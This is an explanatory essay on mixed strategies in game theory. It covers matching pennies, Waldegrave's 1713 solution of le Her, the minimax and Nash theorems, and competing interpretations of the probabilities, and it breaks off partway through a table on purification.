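# Mixed strategies and whether they describe agents that randomise

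## Games, pure strategies and the reason to be unpredictable

In game theory, a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the definite courses of action open to a player, such as heads with probability one half and tails with probability one half. Game theorists have relied on such distributions since the 1920s because many contests have no stable solution without them. A player who "plays heads with probability one half" still puts down one coin showing one face, and economists and philosophers disagree about what the one half describes.

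Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of each party's choice depends on the choices of the others. Examples include chess, poker, wage bargaining and arms races.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

*Game Theory Basics I* (Nachbar, 2023) specifies a game by its players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff function, which gives each player a number for every combination of strategies. An action is something a player can do at some point in the game, such as turning a coin to heads. A pure strategy is a plan that fixes one action for every situation the player may face. A pure strategy for chess would need a reply to every position that could arise. If all players move only once, at the same time, a pure strategy is just an action.

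Payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent a player's preferences. They can reflect anything the player cares about, including money or, for an altruist, someone else's winnings. If outcomes were always certain, only the order of the numbers would matter. When chance is involved, the gaps between them matter too, because the theory assumes that players rank gambles by expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a player must choose between a certain payoff of 4 and a gamble with equal chances of 10 and 0. The gamble's expected payoff is 5, so the player takes it. If each payoff is replaced by its square root, the gamble's expected payoff is about 1.6 and the certain payoff is 2, so the player declines the gamble. Both sets of numbers rank the three outcomes in the same order, but they describe players with different attitudes to risk.

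A best response is a strategy that gives the highest expected payoff against what the other players do. A player can have more than one. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the opponent plays rock one time in six, paper one time in three and scissors half the time. Rock and scissors each have an expected payoff of 1/6, while paper's is −1/3, so rock and scissors are both best responses.

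A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Many games have an equilibrium in pure strategies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens with two hunters who have lost sight of each other. Each can keep hunting the deer, which takes two people to catch, or settle for a hare, which takes one. Catching the deer together is worth 2 to each hunter, catching a hare is worth 1, and hunting the deer alone is worth 0. Both hunting the deer is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. Neither hunter has a reason to randomise, and in the deer equilibrium each would want the other to predict their choice perfectly.

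### Matching pennies

In other games, being predictable puts a player at a disadvantage. In matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal the coins together. If the faces match, Even takes Odd's penny; if they differ, Odd takes Even's. The table gives Even's payoff first.

| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
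| **Even: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

If both coins show heads, Odd loses and would rather have played tails. If Even shows heads and Odd shows tails, Even loses and would switch to tails. If both show tails, Odd loses and would switch to heads. Even would then be losing and would switch to heads too, which returns both coins to heads. These are the only four pairs, and in each one the loser would switch, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

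Suppose Even plays heads with probability *p* and Odd plays heads with probability *q*. The coins match with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and Even's expected payoff is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). If Odd flips a fair coin, *q* is one half and the second factor is zero, so Even averages zero with heads, tails or any mixture of them. The same is true for Odd when *p* is one half. So when both players flip fair coins, neither can gain by switching. No other pair of probabilities has this property. If *q* is 0.6, for example, Even can average 0.2 a round by always playing heads, but then Odd should always play tails.

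The basic reason to be unpredictable is that a fixed choice guarantees a player nothing better than −1, since the opponent may have guessed it, while a fair flip guarantees an average of zero, even against an opponent who knows the probabilities. This guarantee holds only while the result stays hidden. Nachbar notes that in rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who can see the randomising player's move can win every time. A fair flip also averages only zero against the Odd who leans to 0.6, when the player could have averaged 0.2.

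The same reasoning applies outside card games. Military submarines occasionally make a sudden hard turn to check whether another boat is following them, and a pursuer who could predict the timing would escape notice. Nachbar cites a report that a captain of the USS *Lapon* threw dice to decide when to turn.

### Waldegrave's bag of counters

The idea of leaving such a choice to chance is about two centuries older than game theory and came from an argument over the card game le Her. Montmort, a French nobleman and capable amateur mathematician, set out the rules in *On the Game Called Her* and printed the letters in which he and his friends argued over how to play it. The letters appeared in the 1713 edition of his book on games of chance.

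In the two-player version, Pierre deals one card to Paul and one to himself. Paul may keep his card or ask to swap it for Pierre's, and Pierre can refuse only if he holds a king. Pierre may then keep his card or draw a replacement from the pack, but if he draws a king he must keep his old card. The higher card wins, and Pierre wins ties.

Nobody needs advice about a queen or a two. The difficulty lies in the middle of the suit. Fillion (2015), in *The Eighteenth-Century Origins of the Concept of Mixed-Strategy Equilibrium in Game Theory*, treated each player's pure strategy as a threshold, the lowest card he will hold, and computed Paul's chance of winning for all 169 pairs of thresholds. After striking out every threshold that another one beats, he had two left for each player. Paul can switch a seven or hold it, and Pierre can switch an eight or hold it. Out of 5,525 equal chances, Paul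 wins this many:

| | Pierre switches an eight | Pierre holds an eight |
|---|---|---|
| **Paul switches a seven** | 2,828 | 2,838 |
| **Paul holds a seven** | 2,834 | 2,828 |

The best responses in this table form a cycle, as they do in matching pennies. If Paul switches his seven, Pierre does better to switch his eight. But if Pierre switches his eight, Paul does better to hold his seven. Pierre should then hold his eight, and if he does, Paul should switch his seven again.

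Nicolaus Bernoulli, the other correspondent, a Swiss mathematician, thought that Paul should switch. In December 1712 he became the first in the printed letters to mention a bag of counters, which he meant as an objection. He argued that if reason could not settle the matter, Paul would have to put white and black counters in a bag and let the draw decide. The numbers would have to be equal, because having more of one colour would imply a preference that Paul was supposed not to have. If Paul has a seven and both players draw in this way, he does worse than if he always switches, winning 774 times in 2,550 instead of 780.

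The weak point is the equal numbers. Bellhouse and Fillion (2015), in *Le Her and Other Problems in Probability*, remark that some of the best minds in probability and game theory have since repeated the mistake. Waldegrave, an English friend of Montmort's, avoided it. In a letter of 13 November 1713, which Montmort copied out for Bernoulli two days later, he gave Paul three white counters for switching the seven and five black ones for holding it. If Pierre switches his eight, Paul's winning chances are

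(3 × 2,828 + 5 × 2,834) / 8 = 2,831.75

out of 5,525. If Pierre holds it, they are

(3 × 2,838 + 5 × 2,828) / 8 = 2,831.75.

Paul gets the same amount whatever Pierre does, and it is more than the 2,828 that either fixed plan could guarantee him. Pierre can keep Paul to exactly this higher amount by using five counters for switching and three for holding. (Both modern studies reverse Paul's two weights at one point, as the sums in the letter show.) The discovery gained Paul very little, about seven extra wins in ten thousand hands.

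Reference works, including the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credit a James Waldegrave. Bellhouse and Fillion compared signatures on legal papers with the one surviving letter to Bernoulli and concluded that the man was Francis Waldegrave, whose family had followed the deposed James II into exile in France. They also found a 1715 letter in which Montmort seems to say that he had the numbers first, and they leave open who was first.

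Neither Waldegrave nor Montmort believed that the counters solved the game, because a mixture that yields the same against everybody doesn't exploit a weak opponent's mistakes. In unpublished letters that Bellhouse and Fillion translated, Montmort wrote that he would recommend three to five in print, but would quietly tell Paul something else if Paul were facing an ordinary player. Bernoulli, who had come to accept the counters by 1715, replied that three to five was still the solution. He wanted the best guarantee, while Montmort wanted the best reply to the actual opponent, which can be different when that opponent plays badly.

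Montmort had put a second puzzle to Bernoulli, which he also thought insoluble. A father hides an even or an odd number of chips. His son wins four écus for correctly naming even, one for correctly naming odd, and nothing for a wrong guess. Waldegrave's method solves it. If the father hides an even number one time in five, either guess earns the son four fifths of an écu on average. If the son names even one time in five, he averages the same amount whatever his father hides. The son should name even only a fifth of the time, although it pays more, because his father has good reason to avoid hiding an even number.

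### From particular games to a general theory

Until the 1920s mathematicians analysed such games one at a time. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) traces how that changed. In notes published between 1921 and 1927, the French mathematician Émile Borel asked whether a player in a symmetric two-player game can always assign probabilities to their strategies that secure an even chance, whatever the opponent does. He showed that this is possible with three pure strategies and, two years later, with five. He expected the answer to be no for larger numbers, though by 1926 he had left the question open.

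John von Neumann settled the question in 1928 with a proof that covers every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and each player has finitely many pure strategies. Each player chooses the probabilities of the strategies rather than a strategy itself, then draws a number from an urn that matches those probabilities and plays the strategy with that number. Von Neumann reached the result without knowing Borel's notes. When the mathematician Maurice Fréchet credited Borel with initiating game theory in 1953, von Neumann replied that he had seen nothing worth publishing without the theorem.

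When a player draws counters from a bag or an urn to decide what to do, the probabilities are the proportions of counters. Textbook game theory mostly does without the urn. It assigns each player in matching pennies the distribution one half, one half, and the player then turns one penny to one face. Before Waldegrave's letter reached him, Montmort had complained that "what he must do (here and now) is the principal question", in Bellhouse and Fillion's translation, and that calculation could not answer it. He meant chiefly that nobody could work out the right ratio of counters, and Waldegrave proved him wrong about that. But the ratio does not fully answer the complaint, because Paul cannot do "three to five" with a seven; he can only switch it or hold it. The question remains what in the player the distribution describes.

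Some theorists explain mixed strategies by something outside the player, either the opponent's expectations or a population from which the players come. Another answer starts from what Nachbar calls objective randomisation. Each player has a randomising device, meaning anything whose result the player cannot foresee and uses to choose. The player's real options are then probability distributions over pure strategies, and the list of pure strategies is only shorthand for them. The device may be a separate object, like the captain's dice, or part of the agent.

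A subroutine is a self-contained piece of code that the rest of a program calls to do a particular job. A random subroutine here is a part of the agent's own decision process that supplies a random result for the rest of the process to act on. Such an agent, playing Paul, would call for a whole number from one to eight, each equally likely, and switch the seven on a one, two or three. On this proposal, "three eighths, five eighths" describes how the agent works, and a single call determines whether it switches or keeps the card.

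## The definition of a mixed strategy

A list of numbers is enough to define a mixed strategy. For a player with *n* pure strategies, the list has one number for each of them. None is negative, and together they add up to one:

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ = 1, with every *p*ₖ ≥ 0.

In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) treats each such list of probabilities as a point in a simplex, a geometrical figure whose corners are the pure strategies. With two pure strategies the simplex is a line segment, and with three it is a triangle. In rock-paper-scissors, the centre of the triangle is the mixture that gives each throw a probability of one third. The midpoint of the side between rock and scissors gives those two throws one half each and paper zero. The support of a mixed strategy is the set of pure strategies with a probability above zero, so it contains all three throws at the centre and only rock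 and scissors at that midpoint.

At a corner of the set of mixed strategies, one pure strategy has weight one and the others have weight zero. Every pure strategy is therefore also a mixed strategy, though game theorists often say "mixed" only when at least two weights are above zero.

*Randomized Strategies* (LaValle, 2020) distinguishes defining a mixed strategy from applying it. The probability weights on the actions define the strategy, but someone must draw from those weights to select an action.

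### Expected payoffs

Suppose one player, Row, plays row *r* with probability *p*ᵣ, and the other, Column, plays column *c* with probability *q*꜀. The two choices then occur together with probability *p*ᵣ × *q*꜀. If *u*(*r*, *c*) is Row's payoff when they do, Row's expected payoff is the sum over all combinations:

*U*(*p*, *q*) = Σᵣ Σ꜀ *p*ᵣ *q*꜀ *u*(*r*, *c*).

Each additional player adds one more probability to the product. If Even plays heads one time in four in matching pennies and Odd plays heads one time in three, both coins show heads with probability 1/12 and both show tails with probability 6/12. Even therefore wins with probability 7/12 and loses with probability 5/12, for an average payoff of 1/6.

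Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the players draw independently. If both acted on the same coin flip, each would still play heads half the time, but their pennies would always match.

When Column's mixture is fixed, each of Row's pure strategies has an expected payoff against it. Row's expected payoff from a mixture is the average of those payoffs, weighted by Row's own probabilities. Shifting a probability of 0.1 from one row to another therefore changes Row's expected payoff by a tenth of the difference between the two rows' expected payoffs. Most of the later results rely on this property of the formula.

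### Mixtures and compromises

A footballer who shoots a penalty left half the time and right half the time never kicks the ball down the middle. Only the payoffs are averaged. Carfi and Ricciardello (2011), in *Mixed Extensions of decision-form games*, write that a player with a mixed strategy "plays all the strategies of his strategy set". They explain that the player uses each one with its own probability, which means using just one on any one occasion rather than a blend of them.

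Some pairs of actions have nothing between them, as with rock and paper. Where a compromise does exist, like the kick down the middle, it is a further pure strategy with payoffs of its own. It may be better or worse than the mixture. Here are Row's payoffs in a game where Middle is a safe compromise:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 1 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 3 |
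| **Half Top, half Bottom** | 1.5 | 1.5 |

No pure strategy beats Middle in both columns, since Top does worse against Right and Bottom does worse against Left. But the even mixture of Top and Bottom averages 1.5 in either column, so it beats Middle whatever Column does. Any mixture of the two that gives Top a weight between one third and two thirds also beats it. Game theorists say that such a mixture strictly dominates Middle.

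Middle is therefore never a best response. If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Top earns 3*q* and Bottom earns 3(1 − *q*), and the larger of these is always at least 1.5. Nachbar proves that in two-player games a strategy is strictly dominated exactly when it is not a best response to any strategy of the opponent, pure or mixed.

The result depends on how much Middle pays. If Middle paid 2 instead of 1, no mixture would dominate it, and Middle would be Row's only best response whenever *q* lay between one third and two thirds. The result also depends on the payoffs being utilities. If they were dollars, a cautious player could reasonably prefer Middle to the mixture.

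### Why every strategy in the support earns the same

In the game above, the mixture beats Middle, but it never beats the better of Top and Bottom against a given opponent. The same is true of any mixture, because its expected payoff is an average of its strategies' payoffs and so cannot exceed the largest of them.

If a mixed strategy is a best response to what the other players do, every pure strategy in its support must earn the highest payoff available. If one earned less than some other pure strategy, the player could raise the average payoff by moving that weight to the better one, so the mixture would not be a best response. Conversely, any mixture of pure strategies that all earn the maximum also earns the maximum, and so is a best response.

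Rock and scissors each earned 1/6 against the uneven rock-paper-scissors opponent of the previous section, so any mixture of the two also earns 1/6 on average. Giving a tenth of the weight to paper, which earned −1/3, lowers the average to about 0.12.

Nash uses this property as a test for equilibrium. A set of mixed strategies is an equilibrium if and only if each player gives positive probability only to pure strategies that are best against the other players' strategies. A pure strategy given zero probability may do as well as those, but not better. The argument relies on players ranking gambles by expected payoff, as Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) point out in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*. A player who ranked gambles differently might strictly prefer a mixture to every pure strategy in it.

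### A game with one large prize

The same property gives a method for finding mixed equilibria, and the result surprises most people at first. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had students play several versions of matching pennies for money. In one version, Row has a large prize in one corner of the payoff table. The payoffs are in cents, with Row's first.

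| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Top** | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Row: Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

As in ordinary matching pennies, one player would always want to switch, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. Each player must therefore mix, which they will do only if both choices give them the same expected payoff.

If Row plays Top with probability *p*, Column earns 40*p* + 80(1 − *p*) from Left and 80*p* + 40(1 − *p*) from Right. The two payoffs are equal, at 60, when *p* is 1/2.

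If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row earns 320*q* + 40(1 − *q*) from Top and 40*q* + 80(1 − *q*) from Bottom. These are equal when 320*q* = 40, so *q* is 1/8 and Row earns 75 from either choice.

Each player's probabilities are determined by the other player's payoffs. Nachbar warns that a common error is to calculate the probabilities correctly but assign them to the wrong players.

If the prize were 80 cents instead of 320, the game would be symmetric, and both players would play each option half the time. Raising the prize to 320 changes only Column's mixture, so that Column plays Left one time in eight instead of one time in two. Row doesn't play Top more often, despite the larger prize, because if Row played Top even slightly more than half the time, Column would do best by always playing Right, and Row would then do better with Bottom.

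For a prize of *x* cents, where *x* is more than 40, Column plays Left with probability 40/*x*, and Row earns 80 − 1,600/*x*. Quadrupling the prize from 80 to 320 therefore raises Row's average only from 60 to 75, and no prize, however large, would raise it to 80. (Actual players do respond to their own prize, and most choose Top.)

Osborne and Rubinstein use a soldier on night guard to show that the effect matters for policy. The soldier may stay awake or sleep, and an officer may inspect or not. The officer's payoff is 3 for leaving an alert soldier alone, 2 for inspecting one, 0 for missing a sleeper and 1 for catching one. If the soldier sleeps with probability *s*, the officer is indifferent when 3(1 − *s*) = 2(1 − *s*) + *s*, so the soldier sleeps half the time. A harsher punishment for sleeping makes the officer inspect less often but doesn't change how often the soldier sleeps, because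 the equation contains only the officer's payoffs. If catching a sleeper is worth 9 to the officer, the soldier sleeps one time in ten.

### Nash's theorem and the fixed point

Each of these games has an equilibrium once mixtures count as strategies. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, pure or mixed. His first proof, in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), is about a page long. His second, published the following year, is easier to follow step by step.

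Each combination of mixed strategies, one per player, is a point in a geometric figure. For matching pennies the figure is a square, with Even's chance of heads along one side and Odd's along the other. Nash describes a rule that moves each point in the figure to another point or leaves it in place. The rule adds to each pure strategy's weight the amount the player would gain by switching to it from their present mixture, counting a loss as zero. It then divides each player's weights by their new total so that they add up to one again.

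In matching pennies, Even wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose Even plays heads with probability 0.5 and Odd plays heads with probability 0.6. Even's average payoff is 0, but always playing heads would earn an average of 0.2. We add this gain to Even's weight on heads, then divide both weights by 1.2 so that they sum to 1. The new weight on heads is (0.5 + 0.2)/1.2, or about 0.58.

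The rule is continuous, meaning that a small change in the starting point makes only a small change in where the rule sends it. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous rule that maps a solid figure of this kind into itself leaves at least one point where it was.

At that point nobody can gain by switching. Every mixture contains at least one pure strategy that earns no more than the mixture's average, and that strategy's gain is zero. If any other pure strategy had a positive gain, the division would shrink the weight of the zero-gain strategy, and the point would move. Since the point stays in place, no pure strategy has a positive gain, so the point is an equilibrium.

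In matching pennies, the four pairs of pure strategies are the corners of a square. The loser at each corner does better by switching, so play cycles through the corners forever. Carfi and Ricciardello give this as a motive for introducing mixed strategies. The fixed-point theorems require a set that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A finite list of actions does not meet this requirement, but the full square, which includes the mixed strategies, does. A mathematician can therefore want mixed strategies to complete a proof, without assuming anything about how players decide.

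Finiteness also matters, because a game with infinitely many strategies may have no equilibrium. Nachbar imagines a game in which you name a number from zero up to but not including one, and receive a billion dollars with that probability. A higher number is always available and always better, so there is no best response and no equilibrium.

The theorem also does not imply that a mixed equilibrium is a sensible prediction. The two hunters who could agree on deer or hares have a third equilibrium, in which each hunts the deer half the time and gets an average payoff of 1, compared with 2 if both always hunt it. If either hunter becomes slightly more likely to hunt the deer, the other's best response is to always hunt it. Nachbar notes that theorists generally regard the mixed equilibrium of a similar coordination game as implausible, partly because it is unstable in this way.

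### Von Neumann's guarantee

Von Neumann's theorem of 1928 gives a stronger result, but only for finite two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. As Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* states it, the highest minimum gain that one player can secure on average equals the lowest maximum loss to which the other can be held. In symbols,

max over *p* of min over *q* of *U*(*p*, *q*) = min over *q* of max over *p* of *U*(*p*, *q*).

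This common number is the value of the game. Row has a mixture that guarantees an average payoff of at least this value whatever Column does, and Column has one that keeps Row's average payoff from exceeding it.

With pure strategies alone, the most a player can guarantee himself can differ from the least his opponent can hold him to. In le Her, Paul's best fixed plan guaranteed him 2,828 chances in 5,525, while Pierre's could hold him only to 2,834. The value of the game is 2,831.75 chances, which the players can secure by using Waldegrave's counters.

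Nachbar shows that in these games the equilibrium mixtures are exactly the ones that provide the guarantee. In other games the two can differ, as they do in the game with the large prize. Its payoffs do not add up to a constant, since the prize corner contains 360 cents and the other three contain 120 each. Row's equilibrium mixture, half Top and half Bottom, averages 180 if Column plays Left but only 60 if Column plays Right. If Row instead plays Top one time in eight, the average is 75 in both cases. Row can therefore guarantee an average of 75 with this second mixture, whereas the equilibrium mixture earns 75 only when Column plays as expected.

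The safer mixture isn't part of any equilibrium. If Row used it, Column would do best by always playing Left, and Row would then want to play Top every time and collect 320.

### The missing reason to mix

In equilibrium, Column plays Left one time in eight, and Row earns 75 from Top, Bottom or any mixture of them. Row therefore does no better or worse by playing each half the time. Equilibrium requires that mixture because any other would give Column a reason to change, but Row has no stake in preventing that while Column's mixture is taken as given. Column is in the same position, earning 60 from either choice.

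When one side's gain is the other's loss, caution partly explains why a player would randomise. A player who is unsure what the opponent will do has good reason to use the mixture that guarantees the best worst-case expected payoff. But a player who is confident that the opponent in matching pennies is flipping a fair coin has no need to flip one too. LaValle makes the general point that, for a decision-maker who faces fixed costs, the best randomised plan is never better than the best definite one.

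Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that equilibrium captures why anyone randomises. They accept that people do, as when poker players bluff at random or governments choose at random which taxpayers to audit. But a tax authority randomises to influence taxpayers, so it wants them to know its policy and cares whether it audits one return in ten or one in a thousand. A player in a mixed equilibrium, by contrast, is indifferent between the equilibrium probabilities and any other probabilities over the same pure strategies.

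## What the probabilities describe

In the game with the large prize, Column plays Left with probability one eighth at equilibrium but gains nothing by keeping to that probability, so it is doubtful whether the figure describes anything Column does. It could be the chance that Column's dice or urn will pick Left, how strongly Row expects Left, the share of people in Column's position who choose it, or the chance that Column has a private reason to prefer it. The definitions of expected payoff and equilibrium are the same on all four readings, so the mathematics gives no reason to prefer any of them.

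### A draw that nobody can anticipate

John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book established game theory as a field, took the probabilities to describe players who actually randomise. If a player reasons towards a definite choice, a clever opponent may follow the same reasoning and predict it. If the player draws the choice from an urn instead, the opponent cannot work it out in advance, because even the player does not know it before the draw. Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting mixed strategy equilibria*, call this the concealment role of mixing.

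Poker players have an obvious reason to randomise. Opponents will fold to a player who bets only on strong cards, and will soon start calling one who bluffs with every weak hand. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, recounts how the professional Annie Duke played Erik Seidel, who knew her game well and adapted faster than she did whenever she changed her play. She stopped trying to outguess him, adopted a strategy that minimised her maximum loss, and won. One win is weak evidence for the strategy, but Duke had good reason to fear that Seidel would anticipate her.

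What Duke needed was for Seidel to be unsure of her next move. She did not need to be unsure of it herself. Zollman argues that a player's own uncertainty has no value in such a game except as a means to the opponent's, so a player with another way to keep the opponent guessing can do without the draw. Several poker authors recommend tying the decision to details such as how much money the opponent has or how long the player has been at the table. An opponent who doesn't know which details count will struggle to learn the rule, though the rule leaves nothing to chance. (Zollman knew of no formal analysis of this advice.)

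Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that ordinary players randomise. In the children's version of matching pennies, where players hold up fingers instead of coins, a child is usually acting on a guess about the other child or trying to mislead them.

### What the other players believe

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, found it hard to accept that serious people would base important decisions on the flip of a coin. He also objected that players in equilibrium have no reason of their own to randomise. He proposed that each player makes a definite choice and knows what it is. In matching pennies, Even may have settled on heads. Odd doesn't know this and gives heads a probability of one half, and Even knows that Odd does. The one half then describes Odd's belief about Even's choice, although game theorists write it as Even's strategy.

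Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what players must know for such beliefs to form an equilibrium. They call the probabilities a player assigns to the others' actions a conjecture, and call a player rational if the player's action is a best response to that conjecture. In a two-player game, the conjectures form an equilibrium if both players know the payoffs and each other's conjectures, and know that both are rational.

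The proof starts by supposing that Row thinks Column might play Left. Row knows Column's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that Column is rational, so Row can consider Left possible only if it is a best response to Column's conjecture. The same goes for every action that either player considers possible, which is Nash's test for equilibrium. In the game with the large prize, Row can consider both Left and Right possible only if Column's conjecture gives Top a probability of exactly one half. Column can consider both Top and Bottom possible only if Row's conjecture gives Left a probability of exactly one eighth. These are conditions on what each player believes about the other, so neither player has to balance the probabilities of their own actions.

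Aumann and Brandenburger showed that two players can be in equilibrium without common knowledge, which many theorists had thought necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The conditions for equilibrium are harder to meet with three or more players, as one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples illustrates. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while a third player, Matt, chooses between West and East. West pays Matt 3 if the pennies match and nothing if they differ, and East pays him 2 in either case. Everyone thinks that each penny is equally likely to show heads or tails. Matt also thinks, for reasons the others do not share, that the pennies will match three times in four, so he expects 2.25 from West and chooses it.

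All of this can be common knowledge, and everyone is rational. Everyone also agrees that Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to play heads or tails, and that Matt will play West. Yet these beliefs are not a Nash equilibrium, because if Rowena and Colin chose independently, they would match only half the time and West would give Matt an expected payoff of 1.5. To exclude such cases, Aumann and Brandenburger assume that the players' probabilities differ only because their information differs, and that their full conjectures are common knowledge.

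Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate how someone might know another person's conjecture with a car buyer who knows which statistics the salesman has seen about how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her. They say they don't want to make too much of this example. Aumann had already conceded in 1987 that on his view mixed equilibria look "quite special and rather unnatural", because players must act as if they always knew exactly what the others believed about them. He preferred correlated equilibrium, a broader concept that doesn't require this.

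Osborne and Rubinstein object instead that the belief reading predicts very little. If Row gives Left a probability of one eighth, Column need not play Left one time in eight, because Left and Right both earn Column 60. The reading implies only that Column will choose a best response, and in some games the best responses include actions to which the mixture gives zero probability.

Zollman nevertheless describes the belief reading as close to a consensus among theorists who study what players know and believe. The reading fits a single encounter between careful reasoners, where there are no frequencies to explain. But the theorems start from beliefs that the players already have, so they don't explain where Row's one eighth came from. Aumann and Brandenburger say explicitly that their framework describes what players do and believe without explaining why.

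### Shares of a population

In his 1950 doctoral thesis, Nash offered an explanation that assumes much less about the players. He imagined a population of people for each position in the game. They don't need to understand the game, only to learn from experience which pure strategies do well. The probability of a pure strategy is then the fraction of that population who use it.

In a game from Osborne and Rubinstein's notes, two people from the same population meet, and each either insists on a favourite plan or gives way. If one insists and the other gives way, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both insist or both give way, they get nothing. When a share *f* of the population insists, those who insist average 2(1 − *f*) and those who give way average *f*. The share settles at 2/3, where these averages are equal.

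If 80 per cent insist, insisting earns 0.4 on average and giving way earns 0.8, so giving way becomes more common. If half insist, insisting earns 1 and giving way earns 0.5, so insisting becomes more common. The share who insist therefore returns to two thirds whether it starts above or below that level. In a mixed equilibrium, all the strategies in use earn the same. This was puzzling as an account of one player's motives, but in a population it is the condition under which the shares stop changing.

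Mailath (1998) describes evolutionary game theory as built on the assumption that more successful behaviour tends to become more common. The individuals in these models are naive and can be firms, workers or consumers. Osborne and Rubinstein add animals and flowers, which inherit their behaviour instead of choosing it.

The shares do not always settle, however. Osborne and Rubinstein modify rock-paper-scissors so that a tie gives both players a small payoff, say 0.3. The only equilibrium is still to play each action with probability one third. Suppose a few players who always throw rock join a population whose members all mix equally. Against the rest of the population they average 0.1, the same as everybody else. But they earn 0.3 when they meet each other, so they do slightly better overall and spread, which moves the population away from the equilibrium.

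This reading also requires a population. It suits penalty kicks or tax returns, where many people face the same situation repeatedly. It is much harder to apply to two governments in an unprecedented crisis. Even where it applies, the one eighth describes the population as a whole, and any one member may always play Left or never play it.

### A card that does the bluffing

In the population game, the variety comes from differences between people. A single player can also vary their choices from one occasion to the next without randomising, if each choice depends on something the opponent cannot see, such as a card in poker. Ferguson traces mathematical models of poker back to Borel and von Neumann. Bellman and Blackwell (1949), in *Some Two-Person Games Involving Bluffing*, extended this work and found games in which players bluff as often as they should without using a mixed strategy.

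Zollman gives a simplified version. The bettor looks at a hidden card, which carries a number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. The responder's card lies face up. Each player has put $1 into the pot. The bettor can bet $2 or check (bet nothing). If the bettor bets, the responder can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding $2, in which case the higher card wins.

Suppose the face-up card is 0.6. The bettor holds a better card 40 per cent of the time and should always bet it. A bet with a worse card is a bluff. Calling risks $2 to win $4, so the responder is indifferent between calling and folding when one bet in three is a bluff. To reach that proportion, the bettor must bluff on 20 per cent of all deals, or with a third of the losing cards.

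The bettor could draw a counter from a bag whenever a losing card turned up, and bluff on one counter in three. The bettor could equally well bluff with every card below 0.2 and check with every card from 0.2 to 0.6, because the responder can't see the card and faces the same odds either way. For any face-up card *y* of at least one third, the bettor should bluff with a share (1 − *y*)/(2*y*) of the losing cards, and it doesn't matter which ones. In a passage that Zollman quotes, Bellman and Blackwell explain that one allows "the game, which furnishes a random card, to do the bluffing".

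In this version, everybody can see the responder's card. A bluff wins $1 if the responder folds and loses $3 if the responder calls, while checking a losing card loses $1. To make bluffing no better than checking, the responder must call half the time. The responder has no hidden information to base that choice on, and so has to randomise, for example by flipping a coin.

When both cards are hidden, neither player needs a mixed strategy. *On Games Involving Bluffing* (Bellman and Blackwell, 1950) solves a game in which both players put in 1, and the bettor then either folds or bets an amount *a*. The responder should call with any card above *a*/(*a* + 2), and the bettor can bet with any card above the square of that number. For a bet of 2, the responder calls above 1/2 and the bettor bets above 1/4. The bettor's cards between 1/4 and 1/2 are bluffs, since they lose whenever the responder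 calls.

Bellman and Blackwell had expected poker to require mixed strategies, and they report "considerable surprise" at finding that it did not. They could not prove that every game of this kind has a solution in pure strategies, but they showed that, under mild assumptions, a pure strategy can come as close as one likes to the expected payoffs of any mixed one, because the randomness of the deal can replace the player's own randomising.

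### Purification

Players in matching pennies are not dealt cards, but in 1973 the economist John Harsanyi showed that very small private differences in their payoffs can have the same effect. Aumann credits him as the first to break away from explicit randomisation, though Bellman and Blackwell had already described card players who did without it in 1949. Theorists call Harsanyi's result purification, because players who use only pure strategies reproduce the probabilities of a mixed one.

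In Zollman's example, Even and Odd play for the usual stakes, but each also gets a bonus for playing heads, whatever the other does. The bonus is ε times δ, where ε is a small number that both players know. Each player has a separate δ, drawn uniformly from between −1 and 2, that only that player knows. A negative δ makes the bonus a small penalty.

Suppose that Even plays heads with probability *p* and Odd with probability *q*, as far as the other can tell. Even expects 2*q* − 1 + εδ from heads and 1 − 2*q* from tails, so Even prefers heads when

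δ > (2 − 4*q*)/ε.

Odd wins when the coins differ, so Odd expects 1 − 2*p* + εδ from heads and 2*p* − 1 from tails, and prefers heads when

δ > (4*p* − 2)/ε.

Each player therefore has a cutoff and plays heads whenever δ is above it. The chance that δ is above a cutoff *t* is (2 − *t*)/3. Putting in the two cutoffs gives one equation for *p* and another for *q*:

*p* = [2 − (2 − 4*q*)/ε]/3 and *q* = [2 − (4*p* − 2)/ε]/3.

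The solution is

*p* = 1/2 + (3ε² + 4ε)/(2(9ε² + 16)) and *q* = 1/2 + (3ε² − 4ε)/(2(9ε² + 16)).

(Zollman prints a different solution. His equations use the chance that δ falls below the cutoff, which is the chance of tails, and the formula he prints does not follow from those equations either.) For three sizes of bonus, the results are:

| ε | Even's cutoff | Even plays heads | Odd's cutoff | Odd plays heads |
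|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.640 | 0.56 | 0.480 |
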